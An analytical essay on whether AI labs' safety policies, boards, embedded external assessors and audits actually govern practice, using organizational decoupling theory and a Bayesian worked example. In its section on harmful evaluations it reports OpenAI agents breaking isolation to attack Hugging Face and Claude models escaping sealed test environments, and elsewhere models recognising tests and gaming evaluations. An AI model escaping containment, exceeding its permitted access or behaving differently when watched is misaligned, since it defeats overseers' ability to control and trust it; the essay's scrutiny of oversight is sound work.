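Most people who could spot a problem with a model are ordinary employees, who depend on the company's reporting and retaliation policies for protection. The Future of Life Institute scored the labs' whistleblower protections out of 10, giving Google 8, Anthropic and OpenAI 7 each, Meta 6 and xAI 1. The scores cover written policies and survey answers, so they don't measure how the labs treat people who complain. None of the nine labs scored any points for checking whether an employee suffered retaliation in the year after an investigation.

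Meta scored zero on whether it states that confidentiality and non-disparagement agreements cannot prevent employees from reporting safety concerns. It has enforced such an agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of public policy, who faces a $50,000 fine each time she breaches it by promoting her memoir or disparaging the company. Meta's safety staff have presumably heard of her dispute, although it is not about frontier safety.

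In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed an executive who had opposed a planned erotica feature in ChatGPT. The company said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination, and the order of events doesn't show that her opposition played a part. Even so, an employee deciding whether to object to a launch knows only what outsiders know about such a case, and may stay quiet.

### Decisions that a team or board changed

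Successful objections are hard to find in the public record. If a safety team informally persuades a product manager to drop a feature, nobody outside the company hears about it. Many of the ethics workers' successes were informal in this way, and the same is probably true at the labs.

OpenAI has described how its formal safety process worked for GPT-5, which it released in August 2025. Before the release, staff compiled a report on what the model could do. The Safety Advisory Group reviewed the evidence and concluded that one version, GPT-5-Thinking, had reached the High threshold, so OpenAI could not release it without sufficient safeguards. The Preparedness team then documented the safeguards in a second report, and outside testers tried to defeat them. The group's conclusion constrained the release, but this is OpenAI's own account. Because executives supported the process, the case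 also doesn't show what would have happened if they had disagreed. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra would be a better example if the people who ran the internal tests had pressed for it.

Campbell testified that, in an earlier case, Microsoft made GPT-4 available in India through Bing before OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it, according to NeuronFeed's *Musk lawsuit puts OpenAI safety practices under legal scrutiny*. A safety board's power to stop a release is of little use if a business partner can release a model before the board evaluates it.

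The largest decision that a board is known to have changed was about OpenAI's structure. In December 2024 the company proposed to end the nonprofit's control of its business, which its leaders said was necessary to attract investment. In May 2025 the chairman of the nonprofit's board announced that the nonprofit would keep control. By then, critics had asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to intervene, arguing in an open letter that the plan was illegal and would remove important safeguards. The argument about safeguards may have persuaded the directors, but they also had reason to expect trouble from the two state governments if they went ahead.

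## What outside inspection changes, and what it leaves open

Much of what a safety team or board committee decides is never made public, so in 2026 outsiders pushed for closer inspection. Their efforts led to agreements to place evaluators inside two of the labs, a voluntary promise of outside audits in the White House accord, and a lawsuit in California. Such inspection should make it harder for a lab to ignore its own rules, but it is less clear whether it makes those rules better at preventing harm.

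### How monitoring moves the gap

Bromley and Powell distinguish policy–practice decoupling, in which an organization adopts a rule and ignores it, from means–ends decoupling, in which it follows the rule without anyone knowing whether the rule helps. They think the second tends to grow as monitoring drives out the first. Once regulators, funders and rating agencies ask for proof, ignoring the rule becomes risky, so the organization hires people to carry it out and document what they did. But outsiders mostly ask for proof of activity, which is easier to record than results, so their checks don't establish whether the rule helps.

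Suppose an insurer wants proof that a hospital takes infection seriously. The hospital sends every nurse on a handwashing course each year and files the certificates. The insurer is satisfied, though infections may be as common as before. Bromley and Powell expect such arrangements to make organizations more complicated and divert resources from their main work. They also expect repeated reforms, perhaps because a program with no clear effect always seems to need improving.

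Their article reviews other scholars' research and doesn't measure how often one gap turns into the other, so it is more useful as a guide to what to look for than as proof of a trend. For labs, it implies fewer broken promises and more arguments about whether the promised tests mean anything. The arguments shifted somewhat in that direction during 2026. In February, critics accused OpenAI of skipping safeguards that its policy required for GPT-5.3-Codex. By autumn, many were complaining that tests and assessors could not reveal enough. But in between, OpenAI's agents had attacked another company, which would have changed what critics argued about anyway. The thesis also doesn't cover a lab that rewrites a rule when following it becomes too burdensome, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause.

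### Auditors who check the paperwork

The accounting scholar Michael Power described part of the mechanism in *The Audit Society* (1997). In Britain, auditing had spread from company accounts to hospitals, schools and universities. Auditors can't sit through every lesson or operation, so they check whether the organization has a system for controlling its own work and whether the records show that the system ran. Organizations respond by making themselves easy to audit. A university can produce years of minutes from its teaching-quality committee even if no auditor has ever watched a class. The audit then reassures people about teaching that the auditors have hardly examined.

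An auditor of this kind would confirm that a lab's policy contains thresholds, that the testers filed a report and that the right executive signed it. The hypothetical Lab C, which runs its tests faithfully but asks the wrong questions, would pass easily.

The reply to Power is that even a shallow check exposes neglect. Lab A never ran its test, so it has no report to show. Lab B has a report that puts its model above the threshold but no record of any safeguards. Either lab could forge the missing documents, but several employees would have to lie, which is much riskier than neglecting the work. The reply seems to answer Power's criticism as it applies to policy–practice decoupling, but the criticism still seems right about means–ends decoupling.

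Under an Illinois law, audits of AI developers begin in 2028. If the auditors compare each lab's conduct with its own published policy, the standard California's SB 53 already uses, they should catch labs like A and B but would probably miss Lab C. They could also say little against Lab D, which raised its threshold two weeks before the test, unless they had to judge whether a policy change was justified.

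One proposal is to grade audits by depth. Miles Brundage, who had led OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that AVERI's founding framework had 47 co-authors and defined four "AI Assurance Levels". Grades would help outsiders because a company can currently call a review of its paperwork an "audit", and can use the same word for months of work on its models.

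### What OpenAI's assessors may examine

OpenAI's embedded assessors will work on models and tests more than on paperwork. The company named them on November 16, 2026, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It had long used outside testers, and in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) it said it did so to check its safety claims and to "foster trust". The new arrangement could serve both purposes.

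| Assessor | What it will examine | An important limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their own or their successors' safety controls, and whether anyone would notice | OpenAI chooses the employees it may speak with |
| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning | Narrower than the broad survey METR had proposed |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and similar behavior | No public results on models used only inside OpenAI |
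| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo says in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that it will have six people at OpenAI for four months. OpenAI and METR have also agreed in principle on a second assessment, of the systems that monitor OpenAI's models, but have not settled its scope.

Transluce has published the most detailed terms, in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Under these terms, its staff will work on site for six weeks from early December. They will have access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and can read the models' raw chains of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem. They will also see selected tests, many transcripts of earlier runs and the documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe. OpenAI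 must approve each member of the team. It provides computing power and equipment, but Transluce accepts no payment. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access, and Transluce will publicly report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

OpenAI can read Transluce's report before publication and ask for the removal of trade secrets and other non-public information. Apollo has accepted similar terms. OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but not merely because it is unfavorable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Mother Jones, whose parent organization is suing OpenAI over copyright, reported the permitted reasons but left out the last condition. Both assessors may tell readers how the restrictions affected their conclusions. This helps readers, who can at least trust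 a claim less if they learn that OpenAI removed the evidence for it.

Among the principles OpenAI set out in September is that it should also have time to fix problems before outsiders publish them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). This is ordinary practice for security flaws, since publishing one early helps attackers. It makes less sense for a finding that a test is badly designed, because attackers can't do much with that.

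The ban on publishing results about internal models is more serious. Apollo argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that some of the worst dangers arise while a lab is using a model internally, often long before release. If so, the ban keeps the public from seeing results about the models that may matter most.

The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board will receive Transluce's full, unredacted report, and Transluce can take disputes directly to the committee. Information from outside OpenAI's staff could make the committee more willing to overrule executives, though receiving the report does not oblige its members to act on it.

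### The critics' case and OpenAI's answer

The main complaint is that OpenAI promised outside evaluators more access than it gave them. In September, Altman pledged that they would have "employee-like access", and Transluce says its own access is not comparable.

The restrictions on talking to staff may be the hardest to defend. If an employee OpenAI has not approved approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, Boise State Public Radio reports. Such an employee could not tell Apollo that a manager is hiding a bad result without the company knowing. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way, though Apollo may disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something. These limits on publication protect readers from gossip, but they also give OpenAI considerable influence over which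 employees' accounts readers see.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz raises an objection that matters more for decoupling, which is that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. They may discover that OpenAI's tests are poor, which would be evidence of means–ends decoupling. But if executives ignored the results of a good test, the assessors might never hear of it. This limitation is roughly the opposite of the one Power worried about, where auditors check that procedures exist but never look at the work.

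OpenAI responds that no standards exist for such work and that the assessors have deep access where it matters most. Lama Ahmad, who leads the program, said they would see "some of the most sensitive tools and models our researchers use". The company also says its rules have to balance access against security and confidentiality. Security is a reasonable concern, since each additional person who can reach a model's weights gives a thief another way to get them, but it is a weaker reason for keeping assessors away from employees who want to talk. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI chose credible partners for valuable investigations, and that nobody was forcing it to do so.

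### Anthropic's wider access and its conflict of interest

Anthropic has promised to give broader access to a less independent assessor. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic's embedded evaluators will be able to observe training, speak with staff and examine how the company builds and deploys its models, much as an employee could. The first evaluator is the consulting firm Accenture, whose specialist AI business, Faculty, will lead the work. Anthropic and Accenture each plan to spend at least $1 billion on AI safety over five years.

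Accenture also makes money with Anthropic. The two announced a partnership in December 2025 and have run a joint business group since then. Accenture promotes the use of Anthropic's tools in large companies, so a harsh report could hurt its own sales. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the labs they assess. The two companies' press releases did not address the conflict, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Anthropic did not respond to NPR, and Accenture referred NPR to the press releases.

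Financial auditing had the same problem. After the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, Congress barred accounting firms from selling many consulting services to the public companies they audit. No comparable rule applies to AI labs. Anthropic acknowledges there are no settled standards for funding or reporting, and it is discussing trials with nonprofits that would cover their own costs.

Refusing payment doesn't make an assessor fully independent either. METR takes no money from labs for its evaluations, but it has disclosed that it depends on them for access to unreleased models and free computing power, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them. It shares a research center with some lab staff, and some of its people have close friends or partners at the labs. Goodfire's position is also unusual, because OpenAI considered buying it for more than $5 billion and Goodfire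 declined, according to a report in The Information that Mowshowitz cites.

Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety and on AI evaluation for the British government, told NPR that people with the right expertise will probably have met through work. Only a few dozen evaluation organizations exist worldwide. Excluding everyone with a connection to a lab could leave nobody competent to do the work, so disclosing those connections and using a mix of assessors may be the best remedy for now.

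It is hard to say which lab has the better arrangement before either has produced a report. An assessor with a conflict of interest and full access may find a great deal but soften it in the report, while an independent assessor with narrow access may be frank but have little to report. Short and Toffel found that organizations tended to keep their promises when they were observed closely and regularly. That would favor continuing access over six-week visits, but the observers in their study were regulators, whereas the labs' assessors are there by invitation.

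### The employees OpenAI dismissed

In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been its technical contact for the two outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. According to Mowshowitz, all three had been closely involved with METR's report on the attack. He writes that the ostensible reason for the dismissals was inappropriate sharing of information during an outside collaboration on safety.

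The employees say they fear OpenAI is retreating from its promise to the assessors. Korbak called Altman's September pledge an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to quietly walk back. Mikita Balesni, another of the three, said that the week he left, outside auditors were negotiating over small improvements in their access. He asked colleagues why this was necessary when Altman had already promised access publicly, and nobody had a good answer.

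A company that lets outsiders inspect it needs rules about what its staff may tell them, and breaking those rules could justify dismissal. Dismissed employees also have reasons to describe the dispute as one of principle. The answer depends largely on exactly what the three shared and whether anyone had authorized it, and neither is public.

The dismissals may affect the assessments regardless of who was right. Assessors depend on employees to tell them where to look, and employees now know that three colleagues who worked on an outside investigation have lost their jobs. Some will probably tell assessors less than the rules allow, and this might not be apparent from a report.

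### What California alleges

California's suit could go further than any of the assessors. According to ITPro, Attorney General Rob Bonta describes the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control" at OpenAI and a culture that put growth first. These are allegations, and a state suing a company presents the facts in the way that helps its case. The number 80 also means little unless we know how serious each incident was.

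If the state proves its account, that would be evidence that OpenAI's policy, advisory group and board committee did not govern practice as their descriptions imply. A court can also order a company to hand over internal messages and can question executives under oath, which OpenAI's assessors cannot do. Some of the most useful evidence on decoupling at a lab may therefore come from litigation, as some of the testimony about OpenAI's board did.

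But a lawsuit could discourage honest record-keeping. A lab that logs every minor escape from a test environment gives a prosecutor more incidents to count than a lab that logs only disasters. Meyer and Rowan thought decoupled organizations avoid measuring the gap between structure and practice, and fear of being sued would give them another reason to. Judges may also give OpenAI credit for having assessors and a policy without asking what they changed, as Edelman found they did in discrimination cases.

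OpenAI announced its assessors within days of the suit, but Altman had made his pledge two months earlier, and OpenAI linked the program to the White House accord. The program may therefore not have been an attempt to win back approval after the suit, though the suit might have affected the timing of the announcement.

### How much a test result predicts

An inspector who finds that a lab ran every required test still has to judge how much the results show. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR it was very difficult to ensure that results reveal much beyond the specific settings of the test. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford and also spoke to NPR, thinks results become less accurate as testers move from a single model to a product, and then to several AI agents working together. Each step adds more things that could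 change the outcome.

A model may also recognize when it is being tested and behave better than it otherwise would. Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, has warned that labs are losing the ability to evaluate models when the models believe nobody is watching. If he is right, a more capable model could produce better test results without being any safer.

Short timelines further limit outside evaluation. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' abilities in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to evaluate Astra before its release. It reduced the scope of its work and ended up with four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, states that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research said that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice. The former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo blames the labs' bargaining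 power and wants laws that require outside evaluation and specify how extensive it must be. The European Union's AI Act recommends outside evaluation for large developers but does not require it.

The tests are still useful. Conrad Stosz, Transluce's head of governance, considers them among the best evidence the industry has. Mallen thinks there is now fairly strong evidence that when current models cheat on a task, they don't do it for a long-term goal beyond the task.

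A test that finds a danger is usually more informative than one that doesn't, since a clean result may only mean that the testers were rushed or the model held back. Means–ends decoupling is therefore most likely where a lab relies on clean results, especially about how a model will behave rather than what it can do. Calling every weak test decoupled would be unfair, because the science is young and a poor test may be the best one available. The charge is more reasonable when a lab gives testers four days although it could have given them four weeks.

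### Evaluations that did damage

In 2026, some evaluations caused the kind of harm they were meant to prevent. The July incident grew out of a cybersecurity test. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that campaigns on OpenAI's governance, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another managed to communicate, and around 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. They copied some of Hugging Face's private code, and agents also gained access to OpenAI's own research systems. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had reached the open internet from test environments that were supposed to be sealed, and had then entered outside organizations' real systems.

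Outside testers can themselves contribute to incidents. ITPro has identified Irregular, a firm that tests AI systems, as the source of "misconfigurations" that led to incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic.

Both labs say this behavior poses little risk to customers. OpenAI found that its agents were more than 100 times less likely to compromise computer systems in the setup it uses for ChatGPT, and Anthropic says such behavior is unlikely in ordinary use. This is reassuring about the products, but if a change of setup can alter a model's behavior that much, a good result in one setup is weak evidence about another, including the one the lab's own staff use.

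Apollo argues that no test of the finished model could have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Many outside evaluations used to cover only the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo is trying to address this through its new work at OpenAI, which also covers training and internal use.

The investigation afterward also had limits. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher from another nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. There was so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they described as significantly worse than a human researcher's. Greenblatt later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing important details. METR is now investigating Anthropic's incidents.

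Incidents like these, in which a test causes the kind of harm it was meant to detect, are mistakes that labs can correct. It would be decoupling if labs kept running dangerous tests in environments they had little reason to think were secure.

### What would show that an evaluation lowers risk

The most direct evidence of change is a finding that led to a repair. In July 2025, government testers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a computer for its user. Combined with another weakness, these flaws could have let a skilled attacker take over the agent's session. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) cites the work as an example of outside testing that made its products more secure. This is OpenAI's own account, but it is easy to see how such testing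 could improve security, because a tester can demonstrate a flaw, wait for the repair and try again.

Deception is much harder to test this way. If a lab retrains a model and it then stops lying in tests, the model may have become more honest or better at recognizing tests. Planting faults could partly get around this. A lab would train one model to misbehave in a particular way, mix it in with normal ones and see whether the evaluators could pick it out. An evaluation that regularly missed planted faults would deserve little trust when it found nothing wrong. METR's recent stress test of OpenAI's monitoring similarly examined a safeguard rather than a model. Planted faults may be easier to find than ones that arise by themselves, so an evaluation that caught them could still miss real ones.

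Evaluators could also record how often they expect a model to misbehave in use before it is released, then compare that estimate with the actual rate. This wouldn't work for catastrophes, which are too rare, but it could work for smaller failures such as an agent exceeding its instructions. King and Lenox took a similar approach when they studied routine emissions because chemical accidents were too rare. The lab would have to share its records of internal use, and an outsider would have to check them.

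It also helps if the lab can't prepare for the test. MINT Research describes a trial in which, researchers at Google DeepMind wrote, "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". Secrecy prevents a lab from training a model on the answers, which removes one explanation for a good score, though a secret test can still contain the wrong questions.

Repeating an assessment on the same terms would also be useful. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, several labs gave METR their most capable internal models and information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote each lab a private report, and the labs approved which non-public facts it could publish. METR designed the exercise to assess whole companies at intervals instead of single models at release. After a few rounds, outsiders might be able to see whether labs had fixed the problems METR found, if the labs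 let METR publish them.

Even an accurate evaluation lowers risk only if somebody acts on it. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow their six-week pilot with an assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, which is meant to include information on how test results affect OpenAI's decisions to release models. None of the first assessments is set to examine this.

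## What an outsider can infer from a shared structure

The assessors at OpenAI will see part of one lab's practice for a few months. Most people will see none of it and will go on judging labs by their policies, teams and committees. The argument that they learn little this way has four premises:

1. Labs share certain safety structures.
2. Pressures largely unrelated to a lab's practice explain why they share them.
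3. Adopting a structure costs a lab much less than changing its practice.
4. Outsiders can see a lab's structure better than its practice.

If all this is true, an outsider who finds one of these structures at a lab learns little about the lab's practice, because a careless lab would have looked the same. This would hold even if every lab were careful.

### A worked example

Suppose there are 1,000 labs. A lab's practice is sound if the lab tests its models seriously and acts on the results, whether or not a policy makes it do so. An outsider who knows nothing else thinks that 40 percent of the labs, or 400, have sound practices.

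Suppose that at first nobody expects a lab to have a safety policy. Sixty percent of sound labs write one anyway because it helps them organize their testing, and 10 percent of unsound labs write one too. Then governments and large customers begin to ask for policies. Soon 98 percent of sound labs and 90 percent of unsound labs have one, though no lab has changed how it tests.

| | Before the pressure | After the pressure |
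|---|---|---|
| Sound labs with a policy | 240 of 400 | 392 of 400 |
| Unsound labs with a policy | 60 of 600 | 540 of 600 |
| Chance that a lab with a policy is sound | 80% | 42% |
| Chance that a lab without a policy is sound | 23% | 12% |

A lab that had a safety policy from the start may not have changed a word of it, but the policy is now weaker evidence that the lab is sound because so many unsound labs have one too.

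A missing policy, on the other hand, has become stronger evidence that a lab is unsound. But only 68 of the 1,000 labs now lack a policy, so outsiders can rarely use this evidence. It also applies only to labs that face pressure to adopt one. DeepSeek has no published policy, but it answers to a different government from the American labs, so the absence is weaker evidence than it would be for a lab in California.

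The likelihood ratio measures how strong a piece of evidence is. Here it is the share of sound labs that have a policy divided by the share of unsound labs that have one. It was 60/10, or 6, before the pressure and 98/90, or about 1.09, afterward. To update a belief, an outsider multiplies the odds by this ratio:

odds after seeing the policy = odds before × likelihood ratio

A 40 percent chance is odds of 40 to 60, or 0.67. Multiplying those odds by 6 gives 4 to 1, which is 80 percent. Multiplying them by 1.09 gives 0.73, which is 42 percent. With the same factor of 1.09, a more trusting outsider who started at 70 percent would go up only to about 72 percent.

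Seeing several structures doesn't help the outsider much more than seeing one. If a policy, a safety team and a board committee each had a likelihood ratio of 1.09 and were independent evidence, together they would raise the outsider's estimate from 40 percent to 46. They are probably not independent, since a lab that wrote a policy to satisfy a regulator may well have set up the committee for the same reason.

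If every lab has a feature, the ratio is exactly 1 and the outsider's estimate doesn't change. The outsider also can't use the feature to rank labs. For example, all twelve policies in METR's comparison have some provision for accountability, so an outsider can't tell which of the twelve companies is the most accountable just from knowing that each has one.

The percentages here are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. The premises are reasons to think the real ratio is closer to 1.09 than to 6, so they need testing.

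### Testing the premises

Boxenbaum and Jonsson suggest that organizations look more alike the further away the observer is. They cite a study of British public organizations by Ashworth, Boyne and Delbridge, who found a great deal of similarity when they measured compliance with outside pressure, but much less when they measured convergence on a common practice. The labs' policies are likewise similar in outline but vary widely in what they commit the labs to, so the argument covers only what the labs actually share. Few of the twelve policies describe a board committee with clear responsibility for AI risk, so such a committee may still be informative, at least until the White House accord makes it common.

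An outsider will find it harder to tell whether labs share a structure because of pressures unrelated to practice. The first labs to adopt it seem to have been working on a real problem, and the later ones may have been too. Kennedy and Fiss studied American hospitals that adopted a quality-management program and found that both early and late adopters expected to gain efficiency and legitimacy. Organizations can also become alike without seeking approval. Boxenbaum and Jonsson give the example of a state subsidy that leads many organizations to adopt the same structure simply to control their costs.

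For an outsider, though, the labs' motives matter less than whether the pressure affects careful and careless labs about equally. A subsidy open to everyone would push the likelihood ratio toward 1, just as a general wish for approval would. California's law supports the premise because it applies to large developers whether they are careful or not. The Seoul commitments support it less well because eight of the twenty signatories had not published a policy by December 2025. If those eight are mostly the careless ones, having a policy is better evidence than the example suggests, but nobody has shown that they are.

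The claim that formal structures take little effort to adopt is plausible. Brunsson and Olsen studied a radical reform at Swedish Rail that managers expected to cause near chaos. The railway formally carried out the reform, but daily operations hardly changed. Managers found it easier to decide on reforms because the operating departments cooperated as long as their work stayed the same. A lab that wants a policy can start from METR's free template, while changing how it tests may add weeks to every launch.

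But a structure that costs little can still be informative. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) showed that this depends on whether it costs some people more than others. Suppose an employer can't tell which applicants are productive but can see how much education they have. Less productive workers are worth 1 to the employer and more productive ones are worth 2. A level of education *y* costs less productive workers *y* and more productive ones only *y*/2, perhaps because they find studying easier. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least *y\** of education and 1 to everyone else.

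A less productive applicant who gets the education earns 1 more but pays *y\**, so the education isn't worth getting if *y\** is above 1. A more productive applicant pays half as much, so it is worth getting if *y\** is below 2. If *y\** is between 1 and 2, only the productive applicants get the education, and the employer can tell the two groups apart. If *y\** is 0.8, everyone gets the education and the employer learns nothing. If education cost both groups the same, no value of *y\** would separate them.

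A vaguely worded safety policy is about as easy for a careless lab to adopt as for a careful one, since it takes mainly some lawyers' time. A promise to withhold any model that scores above a stated threshold is harder for the careless lab, which could have to give up a product that a careful lab would have withheld anyway. This difference disappears if the careless lab can break the promise without anyone noticing. An outsider can therefore learn little about how careful a lab is from its having a safety policy in general, but can learn more from its adopting a demanding rule that outsiders can check.

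Labs also differ from Spence's job applicants, who he assumed enter the market too rarely to build a reputation for honesty. A few labs publish safety documents frequently, and a lab that broke a promise could find the public less willing to believe its next one. That makes empty promises riskier than in Spence's model, provided that people find out when a lab breaks one.

Outsiders often can't tell whether a lab follows its formal safety structure, because they see structure better than practice. Stelling and colleagues concede that without independent audits, nobody outside can distinguish a lab with good habits and a thin document from one with a detailed document and poor follow-through. Some lapses are visible, however. When xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual public summary of a model's abilities and tests, anyone could see that it was missing. Outsiders also learn more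 from incidents and lawsuits, but irregularly.

A policy could be weak evidence of practice even if outsiders could see the practice directly, but then they wouldn't need the policy as evidence. Poor visibility matters mainly because it lets mistaken beliefs last. In Spence's model, employers learn how productive people are after hiring them, and revise their beliefs until they fit that experience. But an outsider who overestimates what a safety committee does may go uncorrected for years.

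More openness would solve only part of the problem. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) distinguishes trade secrets, a problem that disclosure can fix, from cases in which an AI system games its own evaluation. In those cases, a lab could publish all its files and still not know whether its tests had worked.

### Likeness is not evidence of decoupling

In the example, seeing a policy raised the outsider's estimate that a lab was sound slightly, from 40 to 42 percent, and 392 of the 932 labs with a policy were sound. The example therefore doesn't show that the labs' policies are empty. Whether organizations are alike or different, their structures may or may not govern practice.

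| | Structure governs practice | Structure is decoupled |
|---|---|---|
| Organizations are alike | American nuclear operators, whose shared inspection program Rees credits with greatly reducing the risk of accidents | American corporations that adopted long-term incentive plans and never made grants under them |
| Organization is different | The one multinational in Crilly and colleagues' study that had not joined the UN Global Compact but carried out its own policy well | An invented hospital that ignores its founder's unique code of conduct |

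Organizations that are similar may not be more likely to decouple. Boxenbaum and Jonsson found that researchers had almost entirely neglected the relationship between similarity and decoupling. One of the few studies they could cite, by Rodrigues and Craig, argues that organizations become alike in fairly uniform fields, while decoupling increases in fields with conflicting demands. If so, similarity could be weak evidence against decoupling. But Boxenbaum and Jonsson also raise the possibility that organizations can become so alike only because they can decouple. If this is true of labs, they can all sign the same commitments because none of them expects to change much. Neither idea has enough evidence to help an outsider judge a particular lab.

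### When the same pressure improves practice everywhere

One objection is that outside pressure may improve what labs do as well as what they publish. In that case, all labs would have the same policy and be safer as a result.

Suppose that in the example the pressure also makes 200 of the unsound labs sound, so that 60 percent of all labs are now sound. If the likelihood ratio is still 1.09, an outsider who sees a lab's policy should be 62 percent confident that the lab is sound, up from 42 percent. Nearly all of that increase comes from knowing what the pressure did to the industry, because seeing the policy still adds only 2 points.

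There is some evidence that structures adopted for show can come to matter. Sauder and Espeland found that law schools at first thought they could keep published rankings separate from their real work, but over time staff came to think in terms of the rankings and began to police themselves. Stevens and colleagues surveyed 302 senior financial executives and found that companies were more likely to use their ethics codes in strategic decisions when suppliers, customers or shareholders pressed them hard.

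A structure can also make practice worse. MacLean and Behnam studied a company whose compliance program had no effect on how it sold its products. The program made the company look respectable, which let unsound sales practices grow until they were too widespread to hide. If many labs were like this company, the likelihood ratio could fall below 1, and having a policy would then be a mild warning sign.

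So the objection is a good reply to anyone who thinks shared structures are worthless, but it doesn't help an outsider tell one lab from another. To find out whether practice has improved across the industry, an outsider would need records from before and after the pressure, such as counts of the models each lab tested before its staff began using them.

### When the details differ

Another objection is that outsiders can read the text under the headings. An earlier version of Google DeepMind's policy defined a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, with the example of doubling the pace of 2020 to 2024. The next version required only that the model substantially accelerate progress "from historical rates". It is much harder to tell when a model has crossed the second threshold than the first. A reader who compares the two versions can see this change, which a list of common elements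 would not show.

This is a good objection, and it limits the argument to features that labs share. But a detailed policy does not show that a lab follows it, and a careful lab may have a vague policy because its lawyers worry that details could expose it to lawsuits. Raters can also weaken the evidence they rely on. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that public scoring may encourage labs to make strong commitments mainly for their reputation.

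The details are probably better evidence than the headings, but nobody knows how much better. To find out, researchers would have to check whether labs with more demanding policies also behave more carefully. Stelling and colleagues leave that to future work. Members of the Frontier Model Forum scored higher on the White House commitments, but those scores also depended on what the companies had published.

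### When insiders and courts can invoke a rule

Formal structures can also be useful whatever outsiders infer from them. An engineer who thinks a launch is reckless has a stronger case if she can point to a rule that forbids it. Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, staff could report violations anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and the company promised a way to take complaints about that officer to the board. Most of the twelve policies that Stelling and colleagues read had little or nothing of this kind. Courts may also be able to use a policy, since California can fine a lab for breaking its own.

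Accountability requires more than a written rule. Rost, following the political scientist Mark Bovens, lists three conditions: others can observe the conduct, a competent body can demand a justification, and that body can impose consequences. He thinks American regulation of AI medical devices meets all three. The Food and Drug Administration reviews devices before they go on sale and keeps a database of harmful events, its advisory committees question the evidence, and it can order recalls. This is one analyst's judgment, but it is a useful comparison. California's law attaches some consequences to labs' policies, and a court could demand a justification, but both depend on somebody first finding out what the lab did.

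A safety policy can protect people at a lab where somebody is willing to invoke it, but an outsider can learn little from its presence about whether anyone would. Similarly, a fire extinguisher is useful even if every building has one and having one doesn't distinguish careful landlords from careless ones.

### Observations that discriminate better

Better evidence would be something much harder or more expensive for a careless lab to produce than for a careful one. *Decoding Intentions*, a report from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, discusses such costly signals as a way for governments and companies to credibly show their intentions in AI. It warns that these signals can be noisy and that the openness they require can conflict with privacy and security. Each observation below is probably more informative than the presence of a policy, but each can mislead.

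- A lab gives up something valuable because of a rule it wrote before it knew the test result. Suppose 30 percent of sound labs and 3 percent of unsound ones ever do this visibly. Seeing it would raise a 40 percent estimate to 87 percent, while not seeing it would lower the estimate only to about 32, since many careful labs never face the choice. Anthropic's stronger safeguards in 2025 are the closest example. But a lab can credit its policy for a delay that it wanted anyway, and OpenAI's pauses in 2026 are weaker evidence because they followed incidents.

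- A lab keeps a precise threshold after one of its models has crossed it. xAI's draft policy of February 2025 contained specific capability thresholds. In July the company released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on cybersecurity tests, and in August it published a final policy without them. That order of events looks bad, but a lab may also drop a threshold because it was badly chosen. A lab that explains its reasons, as Anthropic did at length in 2026, gives outsiders something to check, though a lab can also find good reasons for a change it wanted for other purposes.

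- A lab adopted its policy before anyone demanded one. This puts it in the "before" column of the example, where a policy was good evidence, and late adopters have been more likely to decouple in several studies of American companies. The three earliest labs have all since rewritten their policies, however, so their early start is mainly evidence about what they were like at the time.

- A lab publishes facts that embarrass it, such as a failed safeguard or a rule it broke. A careless lab has more to hide and may not have looked for the problem in the first place. The difficulty is that the lab that looks hardest will find the most, and may appear to be the worst. A lab could also admit to small faults so that people will trust it about large ones. Enthusiastic statements of commitment are no substitute, since Fiss and Zajac found that companies that had not carried out a change were the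 ones that proclaimed it most fervently.

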